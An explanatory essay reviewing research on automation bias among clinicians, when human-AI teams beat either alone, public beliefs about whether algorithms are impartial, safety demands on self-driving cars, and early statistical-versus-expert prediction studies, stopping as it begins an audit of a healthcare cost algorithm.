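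*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the most accurate predictions improved nurses' performance by 53% to 67%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by 96% to 120%. Performance can fall by more than 100% because the score depends on the gap between nurses' ratings of emergencies and their ratings of other patients. For example, if nurses working alone rated emergencies three points higher than other patients, a 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a 120% decline would reverse it, leaving emergencies rated 0.6 points below the others.

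Some of the patients whom the algorithm misjudged were easy for nurses working alone to judge. A human check should be most valuable in these cases, but the wrong prediction led participants to misjudge these patients too, even when the highlighted data contradicted it. These results cover the best and worst predictions rather than a typical shift, and nearly all the participants were students. Before relying on its nurses to catch errors, a hospital would still need to know how they perform when given the worst predictions.

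Doctors trained in AI are also vulnerable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

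Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on them. This trial also lacked a group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring the tool.

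In a study Stein describes, clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases with and without AI. Standard AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects held elsewhere, a tool would need to give good advice about 72% to 80% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. Most tools that hospitals buy probably exceed that, so the average doctor with AI can do better than the average doctor without it. But some patients will still be harmed because their doctor had AI. Stein reports that across controlled studies, in 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing automated advice.

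### What doctors catch in real patients' records

People catch many machine errors in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a program had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected the wrong diagnosis in three-quarters of cases and accepted it in the rest. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

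*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial from October 2026 which shows that the kind of error matters. Researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents either drafted by a language model or assembled from standard templates. They analysed 117 cases, 58 with AI drafts.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the child's record, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. An invented symptom may conflict with what the doctor remembers of the child, while a wrong expansion can look normal. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. A hospital that counted only the edits could wrongly conclude that the checking was thorough,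 because the count leaves out mistakes nobody noticed.

About 20 of these errors therefore remained in the 58 documents, or roughly one for every three children. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

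### When a person and a machine beat either alone

Bad advice can mislead people, but they may still do better overall with a machine than without one. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone. It did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

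The effect of combining people and AI varied widely by task. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Across the experiments, adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task, and adding a person tended to hurt when AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions, which make up most life-critical tasks, than on creating content such as text.

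The same supervisor can help a weak program and hurt a strong one. As an invented example, suppose a program assesses 1,000 patients, and a doctor catches half of its errors but also overrules 4% of its right answers.

| | Program wrong in 20% of cases | Program wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the program alone | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 100 | 25 |
| Right answers the doctor overrules | 32 | 38 |
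| Errors by the two together | 132 | 63 |

The doctor is equally good in both columns, but the better program leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. With these numbers, supervision reduces errors only if the program is wrong in more than about 7.4% of cases. But this counts all errors equally, so the doctor could still be saving lives if the 25 corrected errors were more dangerous than the 38 new ones.

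*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. But clinicians working with AI didn't outperform AI alone, or whichever of the two did better alone. Individual trials have shown the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources.

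People and machines can do better together when the person isn't correcting the machine. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which combining a clinician's diagnoses with a language model's was more accurate than using either alone. Groups that paired medical students with models beat groups of clinicians. The researchers pooled opinions that people and models had formed separately, so a wrong answer from the model couldn't influence the person. A second check needs this independence, and a doctor who starts from the program's answer loses some of it.

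### Skills after months of AI use

Hour-long experiments can't show whether people lose skills when they use AI every day. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

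Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced. They may have come to rely on the AI's highlights and searched less carefully without them.

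But the study compared different patients at different times. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would fall even if the doctors' skills hadn't changed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex, but couldn't account for them all. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the fall. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, lower than the earlier rate without it. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, or something else had changed too.

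A stronger study would randomly assign some endoscopists to months of AI use and others to none, then test both groups without AI. Until someone runs such a study, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that AI weakened their skills.

### The dispute over removing doctors

In August 2026, *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose practice. They say that once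 AI alone is consistently better, a doctor who steps in to correct it will probably make care worse.

The last step relies on the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and on the 52-study review, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. It is the opposite of automation bias, but the same doctor can show both, for example by accepting a program's wrong diagnosis because it seems plausible and rejecting a correct one because it is surprising.

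The article cites Microsoft's diagnostic system, among others, to support the claim that AI beats doctors. In another study, Google's AMIE questioned patients in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians rated how well it drew out the patients' complaints favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. In a trial with real diabetes patients, a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for one group, who reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those under standard care. That is useful evidence, but a program that can talk to patients every day has an advantage over a doctor who sees them every few weeks, even if its judgment is no better.

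The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials and that some contradicted the article, according to 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying a *WIRED* account. He pointed to research from February 2026, apparently the Oxford-led trial, in which members of the public got little benefit from chatbots. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying "physicians have to be in the loop".

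Whyte is right that most of the evidence is simulated. The article acknowledges this, and also that a few recent studies found doctors equal to AI or better, including at diagnosing one form of atrial fibrillation. But a simulated study can still be blinded. In the Pakistani trial, the cases were fictitious, but the physicians who scored the answers didn't know which group had written them. The Oxford-led trial is weak evidence for keeping doctors involved, because it tested patients using chatbots without a doctor and had no group in which a doctor supervised the AI.

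The objection about simulation applies equally to the claim that doctors make AI safer. Neither MASAI nor the Penda trials included a group of patients whom AI treated alone, so nobody has tested the article's main claim in ordinary care. Emanuel and his colleagues predict only that AI will be ready to work alone on "some, maybe many" such tasks by 2030. Current liability and payment rules make it hard to run trials that would check this.

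Both sides have something to gain. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA represents doctors, whose jobs are at stake. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad answers complaints about the authors' interests by saying that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He thinks it is entirely possible that doctors will override AI and make outcomes worse, but he sees little use in arguing about the future when doctors need evidence about what to do tomorrow.

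### Ways to reduce over-reliance

**Forming an opinion first.** A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has at least examined the case independently. One randomised trial compared this order with showing clinicians the AI's answer first. Both orders raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% with conventional resources, to 82% when clinicians answered first and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the two orders was too small to show that either was better. The trial measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which order protects better against the AI's mistakes.

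People can also change a first opinion for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then again with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Reading every case without AI first also takes time, so a hospital that wants AI to cut its workload would lose much of the benefit.

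**Showing uncertainty.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

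The ratings were averaged from three language models made by different developers, which gave a partly independent check. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all the models miss the same error, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong. The trial also can't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure was responsible for the result.

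General warnings and explanations have worked less well. In chest X-ray experiments, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. In the American study that Stein describes, biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, which wasn't clearly better.

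Stein reports that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for their decisions, but just following a procedure didn't protect them. Requiring doctors to sign every AI draft may therefore achieve little if they treat signing as paperwork. In aviation, training works better when pilots experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them about failures, but it doesn't eliminate the bias.

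**Passing only hard cases to people.** If a program clears the easy cases alone, doctors can spend more time on the rest, and they don't have to stay alert through thousands of normal scans. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind, learns when to accept a diagnostic program's answer and when to pass the case to a clinician. On old British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But the researchers used opinions radiologists had already recorded, so they had to assume radiologists would read just as well if they saw only the difficult cases.

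The danger is that no one will catch the program's mistakes when it is confident. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a radiologist reading every mammogram would find 90 of the cancers. A program clears 6,000 mammograms by itself, including five from women with cancer. The radiologist reads the other 4,000, which include 95 cancers. If she still catches 90%, she will find about 86, so she reads 60% fewer mammograms but four more cancers are missed. To find 90 again, she would have to catch 94.7% of the 95.

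She might manage that with more time for each scan, but a hospital would have to measure whether she did. The hospital would also need to give radiologists a random sample of the scans the program had cleared, without telling them which those were. Otherwise, it would discover the five missed cancers only when the women became ill. In the nursing study, some patients who were easy for nurses were hard for the algorithm, so a program that uses its own confidence to choose the hard cases may never send a person the ones that a person would get right.

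## Surveys and experiments on whether people think machines are objective

A nurse who follows a program's wrong prediction may believe that the program is more objective than she is, or she may just be busy or unsure of herself. Experiments on automation bias rarely show the reason. Critics of automated decisions often suspect that it is perceived objectivity. They worry about "math washing", in which officials run a contested decision through a program to make it look neutral (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*).

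The evidence that people think machines are more objective than humans is mixed. Many expect a machine to be less prejudiced than a person, but they often rate its decisions as less fair and would rather have a person decide.

### The machine heuristic

In 2008, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar used the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that whatever a machine does must be unbiased. For example, a reader who learns that a program chose the day's news stories may conclude that no editor's politics affected the choice, without asking who wrote the program or what it learned from.

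The idea that machines are objective is older than AI. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) connect it with "mechanical objectivity", the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's term for the belief that photographs and X-rays show nature as it is, free of anyone's values or interests.

To measure the heuristic, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with statements such as "machines are more trustworthy than humans". They then have each person deal with either a machine or a human, keeping everything else the same. If this difference matters most to those who agreed most strongly, the general belief is probably affecting the particular judgement. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim (2019) tested 160 people booking flights. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, and the strongest believers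 in the heuristic were the most willing to give them to the machine. This is good evidence that the heuristic exists, but the experiment was about privacy, and trusting a machine with a card number is very different from trusting it with a diagnosis.

Stereotypes about machines can also be unfavourable. Pethig and Kroenung summarise research in which people see algorithms as more able to think than to feel. Someone with that view might expect a program to add up risk factors without favouritism but not to notice that a patient is terrified.

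### What people answer when asked directly

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making* reports that in 2018, 58% of Americans thought computer programs would always reflect their designers' biases, while 40% thought programs could make decisions free from human bias. Adults under 30 were evenly split, but only 34% of those aged 50 and over thought unbiased programs were possible.

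Pew also described four programs to respondents, including one that scores prisoners up for parole on their risk of committing another crime. About half of the respondents thought this program would be fair, but only one in ten thought it would be very fair. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 10% of the 42% who found the program acceptable said it would be fairer or less biased than the current system, which is about 4% of all respondents. About 15% of all respondents objected that every person or situation is different and a program would miss this. People don't mention everything they believe in answer to an open question, but if most saw machines as objective, more would probably have said so.

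Opinions also depended on the program. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to call the parole score unfair (61% against 49%), but more likely to call a program that scores people's finances fair (45% against 25%). A general belief that machines are unbiased can't explain both results. Respondents may be thinking about how people like them have fared in each kind of decision in the past.

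The 58% figure doesn't show that people consider machines more biased than humans. Someone can believe that every program inherits some bias from its designers and still think human officials are more biased. Pew came closer to this comparison in a December 2022 survey on health care. Among Americans who saw racial or ethnic bias in health care as a problem, 51% expected AI to reduce it and 15% expected AI to make it worse. Among all respondents, 40% expected AI to reduce medical mistakes and 27% expected it to increase them. Yet 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Pew ran the survey nearly four years ago, the month after ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed.

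Asking people about human bias first can make AI look better to them. In 2026, researchers led by Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter published a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. They asked participants how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. Half answered about AI first and half about people first. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, participants who thought about human recruiters first were less worried about AI, and those who thought about AI first were more worried about human recruiters. Boredom with the second question doesn't explain this, because it should have pushed both answers in the same direction.

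The university's announcements give no effect sizes. With about 5,500 people answering in each order, the survey could detect a difference of even two percentage points, so the shift could be real but too small to matter. In *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making…*, also from the University of Exeter, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may emphasise human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. Promoters of self-driving cars did something similar with the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. But the Exeter survey was about hiring, and the same effect may not occur when people think about surgeons or drivers.

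### When people prefer the algorithm

Opinions in a survey cost nothing, so some researchers test whether people act on them. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards it:

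weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Logg and her colleagues found that participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. A weight of 0.5 means moving halfway from an initial guess to the advice, such as from 150 pounds to 160 after advice of 170. They called this preference for algorithms "algorithm appreciation." It didn't extend to national security professionals, who gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

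This experiment tested belief in accuracy more than belief in impartiality, because a guess at a stranger's weight can be checked against the true figure and there is little reason to expect prejudice in either a person's or a program's estimate.

Pethig and Kroenung tested perceptions of impartiality more directly, in three studies with a total of 1,107 women. In the first, unemployed women chose whether an algorithm or a person would evaluate their chances of finding work, and the choice had real consequences for them. They were more likely to choose the algorithm over a man than over a woman. The second and third studies found the same pattern in an imaginary job application and a decision about career development. In the third, the women also thought the algorithm was more objective than a man but saw less of a difference between it and a woman, which may explain the pattern.

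These women seem to have compared the algorithm with a particular person they expected to be biased. If they had simply assumed that machines are objective, the sex of the human evaluator wouldn't have mattered so much. The experiments don't show that women generally prefer algorithms, because the result is a difference between two groups of women. Pethig and Kroenung reviewed 17 earlier studies and found that people regularly preferred to rely on humans.

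In an experiment with nearly 250 people, employers' claims that their AI was unbiased failed to persuade participants and risked causing resentment, according to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*. But Northeastern University describes another experiment in which applicants viewed a hiring algorithm more favorably after learning that it was "blind" to race, age and gender. The second claim may work better because it explains how the program might avoid some kinds of discrimination, rather than only promising that it does. However, a program that never receives an applicant's age can still work it out from the year she graduated.

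In a field experiment with 70,000 job applicants, 78% of those offered a choice chose to be interviewed by an AI voice agent rather than a human recruiter. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so the applicants were only choosing who would interview them. Some may have expected the AI to be fairer, and others may have found it less intimidating or easier to schedule.

### When people reject it

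Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. In several of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. They could earn money for accuracy, and had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human.

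Algorithm aversion is compatible with Logg's result, because her participants never found out how often the algorithm was wrong. People may start with a high opinion of algorithms and then judge them harshly when they fall short of it. If so, this is a particular problem for life-critical machines, because the news covers a robotaxi driving into a construction zone but not the thousands of uneventful trips.

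In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants profiles of loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. They told some participants that a human analyst had made the predictions and others that a statistical model had made the same predictions. In each group, some people saw unbiased predictions and others saw predictions biased against women. Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the human analyst. The gap appeared as soon as they saw one mistake, and it widened when the mistakes were biased against women. They rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased model, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

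Some experiments don't find this penalty. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, told 329 people that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned their university course topics. Whether they got a topic they liked affected their opinion of the process, but who had assigned it didn't. In six other experiments, with 2,794 participants, people who received bad news thought AI was fairer than a human because they saw it as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased reduced this advantage.

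In the best-known study of resistance to medical AI, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. They told some that a doctor would analyse the results and others that a computer would, and described both as equally accurate. Of those offered a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered a computer. In other experiments, on scenarios including skin cancer screening and heart surgery, people were also reluctant to use a machine and were willing to give up some accuracy to have a human.

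Longoni and her colleagues attributed this resistance mainly to uniqueness neglect, the fear that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is different about her. Resistance fell when they described the machine's care as tailored to the individual, or when a doctor kept the final decision. Personnel Today's *Unfair untrustworthy candidates verdict on AI in recruitment* describes a similar worry among job applicants. In four experiments, applicants thought hiring was fairer when a human was involved, because they doubted that AI could recognise their unique characteristics. Even applicants whom the algorithm had accepted felt this way.

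### Outrage and blame

People seem to be more forgiving of discrimination by machines than by other people. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies in which a company's hiring process discriminated against women. Participants felt less moral outrage when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and were less likely to hold the company legally liable. This was because they didn't think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. It also meant that companies got less praise when an algorithm reduced inequality. In seven later experiments with 1,757 participants, people consistently saw decisions by AI as less discriminatory than identical decisions by humans, again because of the intentions they inferred.

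The studies asked different questions, which may be why these results seem to conflict with those of Mok and colleagues. Calling a decision discriminatory suggests that someone meant to disadvantage a group, and few people think a program has such intentions. Calling it unfair can also mean that it was inaccurate or that nobody could explain it. A person could reasonably answer that a program's loan decision was both less discriminatory and less fair than a banker's.

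*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,193 people about algorithms that help decide who gets a job interview or bail. People of all political views and backgrounds condemned algorithms that favoured historically privileged groups and approved of those that treated everyone equally. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as algorithms that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated them as badly as those that favoured privileged groups. For bail, racial minorities and the dominant racial group disagreed. So even if everyone agreed that a machine should be impartial, they would still disagree about which machines are impartial.

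The effect may also be weaker outside companies, or for people who are themselves at risk of discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, suggests that citizens don't hold public bodies less responsible when an algorithm discriminates. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, note that some earlier studies found that even members of groups protected by discrimination law didn't react negatively to a discriminatory algorithm, but only in some circumstances.

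Consulting an algorithm doesn't seem to reduce the blame a person gets when someone dies. Ozer and colleagues gave 2,765 Americans a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions, an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge agreed. In others, it had recommended prison and the judge overruled it. Participants blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than when he had decided without advice, by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale when he agreed with the algorithm and 0.5 when he overruled it. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame on the judge. The differences weren't significant in a second experiment, so it's safest to conclude that the advice made little difference. But some participants blamed a judge more if they thought he had let the algorithm do his job.

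Professionals may still expect the machine to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. The researcher's explanation was that judges expected to get less of the blame if they followed the recommendation and things went wrong. A doctor might follow a program for the same reason, whether or not she considers it objective, but the drunk-driver experiment suggests that the public might not excuse her.

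### How safe people want machines to be

People usually want a machine to be much safer than the human it replaces. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. By comparing the risk levels that people accepted equally often for each type of vehicle, the researchers calculated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about one hundredth of its current level.

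These ratios can be compared roughly with Waymo's record. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe and would meet the first standard. The IIHS figure is 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, which makes them only about three times as safe and would not meet it. The largest reduction Waymo reports, 95% for crashes with a serious injury or death, is twentyfold, which is still short of a hundredfold.

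Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to investigate why people demand such high safety from self-driving cars. One reason was algorithm aversion. Another was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving. A woman who believes she crashes a third as often as other people would see almost no benefit in Waymo's 68% reduction in crashes. She may be right, but most drivers can't be much better than the typical driver.

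People may accept less safety in practice than they demand in a survey. Waymo's paying passengers, for example, presumably never checked whether its taxis were four times as safe as a human driver. Unlike pedestrians crossing in front of a taxi, though, these passengers chose to take the risk.

In Australia, 94% of 933 people surveyed said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares this standard with experts' forecasts of catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons made with AI's help. The survey was about AI in general, so its results may not apply to a particular car or scan program. Noetel co-wrote the survey and argues for stronger regulation. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI is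 safe, so some of the demand for safety may reflect distrust of the companies more than of the machines.

Taken literally, the aviation standard would rule out most medical AI for a long time. By the rule of three, showing that a program causes no more than one death per 30 million patients would take about 90 million uses without a death. Penda's Kenyan clinics, which see over 1,000 patients a day, would need nearly 250 years to reach that number. Human doctors don't come close to this standard either, given how often diagnostic errors cause serious harm. But the 94% doesn't prove that people hold AI to a higher standard than doctors, because they might want aviation-level safety from doctors too if asked.

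UNSW BusinessThink's commentary *Why do we trust failing humans more than we trust flawless AI?* argues that people hold AI to a stricter standard than humans. It says that more than 1,000 people die on Australian roads each year without anyone proposing to ban human drivers, but that a single death caused by a self-driving car would lead to calls to ban the cars. The Cruise case partly supports this. California suspended the company's driverless permits after one pedestrian was seriously injured, though Cruise had also failed to tell regulators the whole story.

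### Why people refuse a machine they think is impartial

Most of these results are consistent with each other if people think a machine can be impartial but sometimes wrong. A patient might accept that a diagnostic program is right for 90% of people of every race, and still refuse it because she thinks her case is unusual and she is one of the other 10%. She could be right, though most patients can't be in that group, and she may feel that a doctor who listens to her is more likely to notice what is unusual.

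The data scientist César Hidalgo, whose work the UNSW commentary draws on, found that people judge machines mainly by their results and other people more by their intentions. They partly excuse a program that discriminates because it didn't mean to, but good intentions can't excuse one that runs someone over. This would explain why people can be less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person and still demand that a self-driving car be several times as safe as they are.

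Most of the evidence that people see machines as less prejudiced comes from hiring. The main exception is Pew's question about racial bias in health care. Longoni, Shariff and Liu studied medicine and driving, but they measured whether people would use a machine and how safe it had to be, and didn't directly test whether people thought it was impartial. The hiring results may not apply to an emergency department. Job applicants may worry most about prejudice, but a patient with chest pain is more likely to worry that someone will miss a heart attack, and an impartial machine could still make that mistake.

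*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 people judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. This gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely looked at the recommendation. Among Black liberals, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

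Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The experiments were about courts, but hospitals could do the same by having a doctor sign every AI draft. Her signature might satisfy patients even if, like many people who supervise machines, she missed most of the errors.

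## Audits of algorithms: where impartiality holds and where it fails

Many people expect a machine to be less prejudiced than a person, even when they would rather not use one. Researchers can test this belief by auditing an algorithm: running it on many people's cases and comparing the results between groups. The best and oldest evidence for this belief comes from rules simple enough to work out by hand.

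### Simple rules against expert judgement

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners released on parole. He listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

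In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical methods. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Meehl had originally counted one study in the experts' favor, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.

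Grove and Meehl also summarise an analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and other colleagues published in full in 2000. The studies covered medical diagnosis, the results of treatment, parole violations and bankruptcies. The researchers counted one side as better only if the gap was at least as large as 60% right against 50%. By that test, the rule was better in 64 studies, the experts in eight, and the two were about even in the other 64. The experts usually had all the information the rule used, and more. How experienced they were made little or no difference to the results.

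The case for rules is weaker in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that rules and doctors probably differ because they use different cut-offs, so which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

One clear advantage of rules is that they give a fact the same weight every time. Lewis Goldberg (1970) tested how much this consistency improves accuracy. For each of 29 clinical psychologists, he fitted a formula to the psychologist's judgements of patients' personality tests. The formulas were usually more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they applied the same knowledge without the inconsistency.

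Experts can disagree widely. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight specialist pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, to examine slides of 792 suspected melanomas. All eight agreed in only 53.5% of cases. For non-invasive melanoma, an early form that hasn't grown into the deeper skin, they all agreed on just 10 of 73 cases. One pathologist diagnosed this form in 4.7% of the lesions and another in 18.6%.

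Pathologists also sometimes change their diagnosis when they see the same slide again. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes an American project in which pathologists examined the same slides twice, at least eight months apart. Joann Elmore and colleagues reported in 2017 that the pathologists repeated their diagnosis for 83% of the more advanced invasive melanomas, 63% of the earliest invasive ones and 35% of moderately abnormal moles.

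A program could easily be more consistent than this without being impartial. If one of Goldberg's psychologists had rated women as more disturbed than men who gave the same answers, the formula would have done so too, for every woman. Programs that learn from experts' labels have the same problem. In 72 cases, the eight pathologists couldn't reach a majority, so the most experienced one decided. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others. A program trained on these labels could learn that person's tendency and apply it in every hospital that bought the program.

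### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use software to find patients who need extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one such program. The program scored about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*.

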